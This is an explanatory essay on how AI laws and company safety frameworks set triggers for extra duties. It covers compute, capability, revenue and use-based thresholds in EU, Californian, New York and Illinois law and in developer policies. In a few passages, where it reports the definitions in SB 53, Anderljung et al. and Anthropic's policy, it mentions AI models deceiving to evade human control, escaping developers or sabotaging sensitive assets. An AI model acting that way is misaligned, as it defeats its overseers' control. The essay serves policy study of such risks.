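# Regulatory thresholds for advanced AI: capability triggers, broad rules and the cost to innovation

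## What a regulatory threshold is and which ones are in force

A regulatory threshold is the point at which a rule subjects a product, company or activity to extra requirements. Thresholds are common in older fields of law. A bank above a certain size faces closer supervision, and a plant that stores more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical must file a safety report. Laws on artificial intelligence need thresholds because the term covers everything from spam filters to models that write and run their own software, and few legislators want to impose the same requirements on both.

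Since 2023, several governments have written rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Each rule must define whom or what it covers. A legislature can base that definition on what a model can do, how much computing power was used to train it, how large its developer is, or what people use it for. These tests cover different systems, and much of the debate over AI regulation is about which to use.

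### Kinds of trigger

A compute threshold is a regulatory trigger set at a given amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This model would be subject to the European Union's stricter duties, which start at 10^25 FLOP, but not to California's, which start at 10^26.

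A capability threshold is a trigger based on what a model can do, such as give substantial help with a cyberattack. A regulator cannot determine this from the model's size, so somebody has to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do a specified harmful task or help a person do it.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A hypothetical threshold might allow one chance in a million per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people. Regulators could then derive capability thresholds by asking which abilities would push the likelihood past that limit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is precise about severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". According to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk"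 is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or damages property worth over $1 billion. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

A company-based threshold depends on a property of the developer, such as annual revenue or research spending. SB 53 also has one, since its heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

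A use-based rule attaches duties to an application, such as hiring or credit scoring, regardless of which model it uses. For example, a rule for software that ranks job applicants applies whether the software uses the most expensive model or a simple statistical program.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Training compute and revenue are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the risk a rule targets. A rule based on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering systems that pose little of that risk. For example, a threshold based on compute alone would cover an enormous model that can only forecast the weather. Such a rule can also be under-inclusive, missing systems that do pose the risk, such as a small model further trained on virology data until it gives useful advice on pathogens.

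A threshold can cover harmless models or miss worrying ones, and moving it reduces one error while increasing the other. If a legislature raises a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, it exempts some harmless models and probably some worrying ones too. To reduce both errors, it needs a proxy that tracks the danger more closely than compute does.

A law's coverage also depends heavily on whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or". Requiring two tests to be met narrows the coverage, which reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, while requiring only one of them has the opposite effect. American drafters have mostly used "and". The European Union chose "or". Its law ordinarily relies on a numerical threshold but also allows individual models that fall below it to be designated.

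In SB 53, California's legislature chose to risk covering too few models for now rather than too many. The opening findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The legislature is betting that the gravest dangers will appear first in the largest models.

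### The two layers of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It has one set of duties that depend on how an AI system is used and another for general-purpose models, and a single product can fall under both.

The use layer has several grades. The Act bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring. It classes systems as high-risk if they are intended for use in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit, or in a regulated product. Most of the Act's requirements apply to these systems, including a conformity assessment before they reach the market. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Certain other systems are subject only to transparency duties. The provider of a chatbot, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing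 with a machine.

The other layer concerns models that have no single intended use. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued guidelines that set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for counting a model as general-purpose. The model must also generate language, or images or video from text, and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A model below the threshold may still qualify if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define, and one above it may fall outside, as a model built only for weather forecasting probably would.

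Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Recital 110, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*), mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the compliance summary *EU AI Act*.

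Under Article 51, a model can fall into this group in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if suitable technical methods, such as benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under paragraph 2, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

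Formally, Europe has a capability threshold, and computation serves only as evidence that a model has met it. In practice, classification depends mostly on the amount of computation, because Article 51 names no benchmark or score that a model must reach. Under Article 52, a provider may challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the computation threshold.

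The Act also defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms, as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. A model qualifies by matching the leading models, however dangerous or harmless they are, rather than by having a specific ability such as breaking into a hospital's network. The European Commission's question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), accepts that which models belong to this class may change as the state of the art advances. It describes the 10^25 figure as an initial way to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

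A fixed threshold will stop matching a definition that changes over time, so Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when technical change makes this necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require the full legislative procedure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold in the consolidated text was still 10^25.

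When the Commission designates a model individually, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. In the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the computation used for training, which can be indicated by estimated cost, time or energy consumption. They also include the model's input and output modalities, such as text or images. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces alongside its *Article 51*, adds the number of users and the model's level of autonomy.

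Several of these criteria again measure size, but the number of users measures reach, which has little to do with ability. A middling model could qualify under that criterion if half the continent's businesses depended on it, and a count of training operations would not identify such a model.

### The measures side by side

The table compares the European Act with five American measures. Two of the five have no legal force because a president revoked one and a governor vetoed the other. They matter because their numbers reappear in later laws.

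| Measure | Trigger | Main duties | Dates and status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules by use | Intended use: prohibited, high-risk or subject to transparency | Bans; conformity assessment and other requirements for high-risk systems; disclosure to users | In force since August 2024, applying in stages; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Generality (indicative line 10^23 FLOP); systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission designation | Documentation, copyright compliance and training summary for all; evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity for systemic-risk models | Duties apply since August 2025 |
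| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | Signed October 2023; revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost | Safety protocol, means of full shutdown, outside audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports; published safety framework and risk summaries for large developers | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
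| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with a yearly independent audit of large developers | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

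### How the American laws came to share a template

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy. President Trump's revocation of the order removed it from federal policy, but by then California's legislature had used it in SB 1047 and added a cost condition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis describes SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent the catastrophic harms that many experts had warned of. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in part that it considered a model's size but not its use, and then convened a working group of experts to propose a different policy. SB 53 followed a year later and requires considerably less. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

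SB 1047's cost condition did not survive. A threshold in dollars exempts larger training runs as computation gets cheaper. A training run of 10^26 operations that costs $120 million this year would cost $60 million once prices halve, and would then have fallen outside SB 1047 even though the model was just as capable.

SB 53 instead sorts developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a foundation model (California's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Intending to use that much computing power is enough, so the law can apply to a company while training is still in progress. A firm that lightly adapts someone else's very large model appears not to be covered, because the definition depends on the computing power that the developer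 itself has used or intends to use.

Developers in this lower tier have few duties. They must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses; they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk; and they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large frontier developers, those above the revenue line, have heavier duties. They must write and publish a safety framework, follow it, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The civil penalty clause, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large frontier developers. A company with a model trained using 10^27 operations and $400 million in sales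 would therefore have duties under the chapter but face no fine under that clause. Revenue is also a crude measure of size, since a young laboratory can raise billions from investors before it has many sales.

The framework contains a kind of capability threshold. AGORA's text requires each large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards based on those assessments. The state does not set the thresholds, but a developer that fails to comply with its own framework is liable to the penalty, which gives the thresholds it chose some legal force. Tests of capability therefore determine what a developer must do under its framework, once computation and revenue have determined that it must write one.

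New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the formula of SB 1047, which combined 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in computing cost, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The governor signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that an amendment would follow, and she signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definitions almost word for word.

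New York's act differs in supervision. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and charges large developers for the office's running costs. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, large developers must have a current disclosure statement and renew it every two years. They must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI, which slightly reduces over-inclusion.

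Illinois added an audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Skadden regards the audit as a significant step beyond California and New York in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill as engrossed before final passage, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer, forbids payment that depends on the result, and gives the developer 30 days from receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks whether the company has a framework, follows it and has the internal controls to do so, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin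 in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all of them. Drafters elsewhere have also copied the numbers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill, HB 286, which used 10^26 operations and $500 million, died in the state senate in 2026 after a hostile letter from the White House. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, has the same compute threshold. Copying a figure makes laws more consistent across jurisdictions, but it also repeats any errors in the figure, and it doesn't show that 10^26 is the right threshold.

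Federal law could still override the state laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But as of the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

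California also has a way to revise its definitions, though it is weaker than Europe's. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review every year whether its definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer still fit the technology. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

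### Five positions on the trigger

Most people who work on these laws would accept some mixture of triggers. They disagree about which should come first and whether there should be new duties at all.

Supporters of capability thresholds want duties to begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, because that ability is what the rule is meant to address. Supporters of compute thresholds reply that regulators need a line that developers can calculate in advance and outsiders can check, and that training compute comes closest to meeting that need. Those who favour company-based rules would instead regulate the few developers with the largest revenues or research budgets, because they think oversight should cover an organisation and its practices across all the models it builds. Advocates of use-based rules argue that harm arises where people put a system to work, so the law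 should set duties for hiring, lending or medicine and not regulate the underlying model. Others would rely on existing law for now, because they expect early and poorly informed regulation to stop more useful work than harm.

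## The case for triggering on capability

Supporters of capability thresholds argue that regulation should depend on what a model can do, because its abilities are what make it dangerous. A model that can guide a person through the laboratory work of making a pathogen would be just as dangerous if it had taken a tenth of the computation to train. A threshold based on that ability would exempt models that lack it, whatever their size, and would cover a dangerous model that a small team built cheaply with better data or a new training method.

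### Where the proposal came from

One early version came from a developer, OpenAI. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect, audit and restrict any project above a threshold of "capability (or resources like compute)". It also argued that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, because applying similar standards to ordinary systems would draw attention away from the most powerful ones.

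The post doesn't specify the threshold, but it compares the risks of "today's systems" with those of other internet technologies, which implies that OpenAI's own products of the time fell below the threshold. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in that reading, although the exemption would have helped its smaller competitors too.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a regulatory proposal. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of these capabilities included enabling a non-expert to design and synthesise a new biological weapon, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading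 human control by deception. They acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a statute.

Most AI rules at the time, existing or proposed, dealt with the settings in which people used a system, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules valuable but gave three reasons they would miss some of the gravest risks. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and users often find more of them after release. Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Models also spread, and a rule for hospitals or banks does little to stop a criminal who has a copy. After Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on public websites within a week.

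However, the definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. The paper cites a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. It argues that more targeted laws should deal with such tools, whose developers can usually foresee the harm. That may be sensible, but it means the paper's version of the threshold would cover only general-purpose models, not every dangerous model "however it was built".

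### From an unacceptable harm to a testable line

"Dangerous capability" is too vague to test until someone decides which harm is unacceptable, works out how a model could contribute to it, and identifies the ability the model would need to do so.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those when making decisions. A risk threshold directly expresses what people are unwilling to accept, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much a given model adds to the likelihood of a catastrophe. Testing what the model can do is easier. Koessler and colleagues also think that regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

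The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four large developers, reached a similar view. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes capability thresholds as a compromise, because capability is more closely linked to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. The paper contrasts AI regulators, who lack accident data and an understanding of how AI systems fail, with aviation regulators, who have both for aircraft and can therefore limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

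This example of the derivation uses invented figures. Suppose a regulator decides that no single model may add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a cyberattack that cuts off power to a large region for a week.

The regulator then needs a risk model, which describes the path from the AI system to the harm. Its analysts estimate that criminal groups make ten serious attempts a year, and that each attempt must get through three steps:

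- break into the power company's office network, which 10% of attempts manage;
- move from there into the systems that control the grid, which 2% of the remaining attempts manage;
- disable the equipment before the operators can intervene, which 0.5% of the remaining attempts manage.

The chance of success per attempt is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.00001, without any help from AI. With ten attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.01% a year.

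Next, the analysts look for the ability that would use up the allowance. A model that writes more convincing phishing emails might double the success rate at the office network. The yearly probability would rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, well within the limit. But a model that raised the success rate for disabling equipment from 0.5% to 10% would push the yearly probability to about 0.2%, which is too high. If the other two steps stay the same, the highest permissible success rate *p* for disabling equipment satisfies

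10 × 0.1 × 0.02 × *p* − 0.0001 = 0.001

which gives *p* = 0.055. The capability threshold is therefore a model that raises a typical group's success rate at disabling grid equipment to 5.5%.

To test for this, the developer could give the model and a replica of the control system to teams of programmers with no experience of power grids, and count how many succeed. Small trials would be unreliable. With 40 teams, a trial of a model at the threshold would have no successes about one time in ten. The developer might therefore set an early-warning line at 2% and add easier tasks that show progress sooner. The margin below the threshold also allows for improvements that users make later, and gives the developer time to prepare safeguards.

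Safeguards can make a model above the capability threshold acceptable. Suppose a new model raises the success rate for disabling equipment to 20%. Without safeguards, it would add about 0.39 percentage points of risk a year, nearly four times the allowance. If filters and access controls denied useful help to nine groups in ten, it would add about 0.04 points, which is within the allowance, so the developer could release it.

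The 5.5% threshold depends on guesses. If criminals make 100 attempts a year rather than ten, it falls to 1%. Abilities also combine, so if the same model doubles the success rate at the office network, the threshold for disabling equipment halves to 2.75%. A developer that tests each ability against its own threshold could therefore approve a model whose moderate improvements together exceed the limit. The derivation is still useful because others can see where the guesses are and dispute them.

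### Thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any of the laws described above took effect. The announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain capability levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets out the four thresholds below. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for the two chemical and biological thresholds.

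| Threshold | What crosses it | What a developer should then be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significant help for people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in making or obtaining and using a potentially catastrophic weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
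| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | The same, even against well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Wide access to sensitive assets, heavy reliance on the system, and enough autonomy and subterfuge to make catastrophic sabotage plausible | The system will not carry out such sabotage |
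| Automated research and development | Ability to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that probably results from automation | Neither outsiders, including state-backed teams, nor insiders can use the model to cause catastrophe, and it is unlikely to cause one autonomously |

The sabotage threshold departs from the simple argument that danger lies in what a model can do, because it depends only partly on capability. It also depends on an organisation relying on the model and giving it access to sensitive assets, so the same model could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another.

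OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets two capability levels. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

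These definitions rely on words such as "significantly" and "severe", so two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed one. The companies also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set separate levels for cybersecurity, but the table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, has no row for it.

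All three companies make the decision internally. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before release. At Anthropic, the April policy gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway. A later revision let the trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

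In September 2026, OpenAI designated a model as Critical, its highest level, for the first time, based on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity capabilities. It still released the model, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. By the company's assessment, the model can significantly help people with basic training produce known weapons, and so needs the matching safeguards, but it cannot replace a leading specialist in developing new ones.

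### Who sets the line, and who can move it

A company that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic's policy has changed enough to show why this matters.

Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The May 2025 edition of the policy still allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had implemented the stricter safeguards and carried out a follow-up assessment.

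The February 2026 rewrite of the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that overall risk depends on several developers, and that if a careful company stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor in reaching a "highly capable" model, and that promise lasts only as long as it believes its lead is significant. The other is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own fall short. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy no longer requires it to pause in a close race with less careful rivals.

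Anthropic has also reworded the thresholds. In April, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, Anthropic had raised the required capability to replacing one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and lowered the required damage to the level of COVID-19. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic describes this as a clarification and not a substantive change. But the change seems substantive, because a model could significantly help an expert-backed team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

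The threshold for automated research also became harder to meet. The April text compared the pace of AI progress with the pace the company would expect without significant AI contributions. The July text requires the pace to be double both that expected pace and the fastest pace the company has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such contributions.

None of this proves bad faith. Anthropic publishes each version and usually explains the changes. It wrote the policy when language models were little more than chat programs, so the policy was bound to need revision. The novel-weapons wording is also easier to apply than "significantly help". But the people who approve the changes lead a company that wants to release its models, and Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 against the new wording.

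Such revisions also affect legal duties. California's SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its own framework, but it also lets the developer change that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company that expects to cross one of its own thresholds can therefore lawfully change the threshold first.

Supporters of capability thresholds can accept all of this and still defend the trigger. The weakness is in letting developers set the threshold, which a public body could do instead. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate.

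### A line set by the government: Executive Order 14409

The US government has begun to set a capability threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designates these models after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute or revenue figure.

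It also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. That release may come well before the public launch. The purpose is partly to use these models for defence, as well as to guard against the threat they may pose. Another section tells officials to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

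Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme. The clause does not stop Congress from creating one by statute.

The order addresses the complaint that companies set their own thresholds, but its criteria are classified. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the criteria, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards. Secrecy has a justification, since a published benchmark could show attackers which abilities the government fears most and let developers train for the test. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is in the right place, which they can do when Anthropic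 publishes a new version of its policy.

Ropes & Gray also thinks that participation in a voluntary arrangement may come to be expected if most large developers take part. So far, the order shows that a government can define a trigger by capability, but not that such a trigger can support binding duties, which depends on whether the tests are reliable enough for a court and how well agencies carry out the work.

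### Capability is known only after training

A developer can test a model only once it exists, so a rule that takes effect when a test shows a dangerous ability misses the danger that arises before the test. Anderljung and colleagues noted that thieves could steal a model before its release. Developers may also use a new model internally for months, and Anthropic's thresholds for sabotage and automated research are mostly about such use. A duty to test shortly before public release would come too late for these risks.

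Developers can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions during training and leaving a margin below the threshold. Under Anthropic's first policy, tests were supposed to give warning a sixfold increase in scale before the dangerous level. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reassurance is weaker if some abilities appear suddenly, as Anderljung and colleagues believed, though they acknowledged that other researchers dispute this.

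Early warning is even harder when the ability is broad. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research at the time, but said that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. Such precaution makes sense when a test is inconclusive, but it means that the duty to report no longer depends on a demonstrated capability.

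A model's abilities can also grow after release without another large training run. Users can train it further on specialised data, connect it to a search engine or other software, or find instructions that make it reason more effectively. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to reassess a model's risks and update its safeguards whenever they learn something significant about its capabilities. A company can do this while the model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of the weights once it has published them.

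Their definition of a frontier model covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, which allows for capabilities that are discovered late. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models might qualify, and to refine the category as evidence accumulated. They suggested using a very large amount of training computation as a starting point for identifying these models before anyone could test them. In a footnote they mentioned 10^26 FLOP, the figure that Executive Order 14110 adopted three months later.

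## The case for triggering on compute or company size

A law that relies on capability tests needs a way to decide which models to test. Most new models are far too weak to help anyone build a weapon, and a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations takes time and money. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues that without a compute threshold every new model would have to go through those evaluations, which the largest companies could afford but many startups could not.

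Supporters of compute thresholds want a first filter that developers can easily apply before they start training. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable metric then available for this purpose. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in a 2025 law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Lennart Heim helped write both papers, so they are not independent endorsements. Both teams want the threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, and warn against treating it as a measure of danger.

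### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb for training compute is C = 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

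C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens falls short of both the European threshold for systemic risk (10^25 FLOP) and the American threshold (10^26). A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold but only 38% of the American one. The amount of training data matters as much as the number of parameters. If the developer trained the smaller model on 24 trillion tokens instead, it would cross the European threshold with no added parameters.

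Sparse models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones. A sparse model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, needs about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would take up more storage than either of the other two models but need the least compute to train.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its listed speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations takes roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips for ten weeks. Real runs need more because chips rarely reach their listed speed. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can make this estimate without seeing the model.

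Both methods depend on what the law requires developers to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial training run. In the models they looked at, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute, and other companies often fine-tune the same model many times, so a regulator who included it would have to keep recounting. European and Californian law count later training as well. The 1% figure predates reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which get more of their ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the broader count may now be safer. But it is also harder to calculate, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), and someone must then decide how much of the large model's compute to count toward the small model's total.

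### What regulators gain from it

The main advantage of a compute threshold over a capability test is that a developer knows before training whether the rule will apply. It chooses the number of parameters and the amount of data in advance, and has to budget for the chips anyway. It can therefore protect the weights from theft during training.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the working group that Newsom convened after his veto, compared several kinds of threshold on this point. A threshold based on the number of users comes even later than one based on tests, because a developer learns how many people rely on the model only after release. A duty to take care over training data does little good if the developer learns after release that the duty applied.

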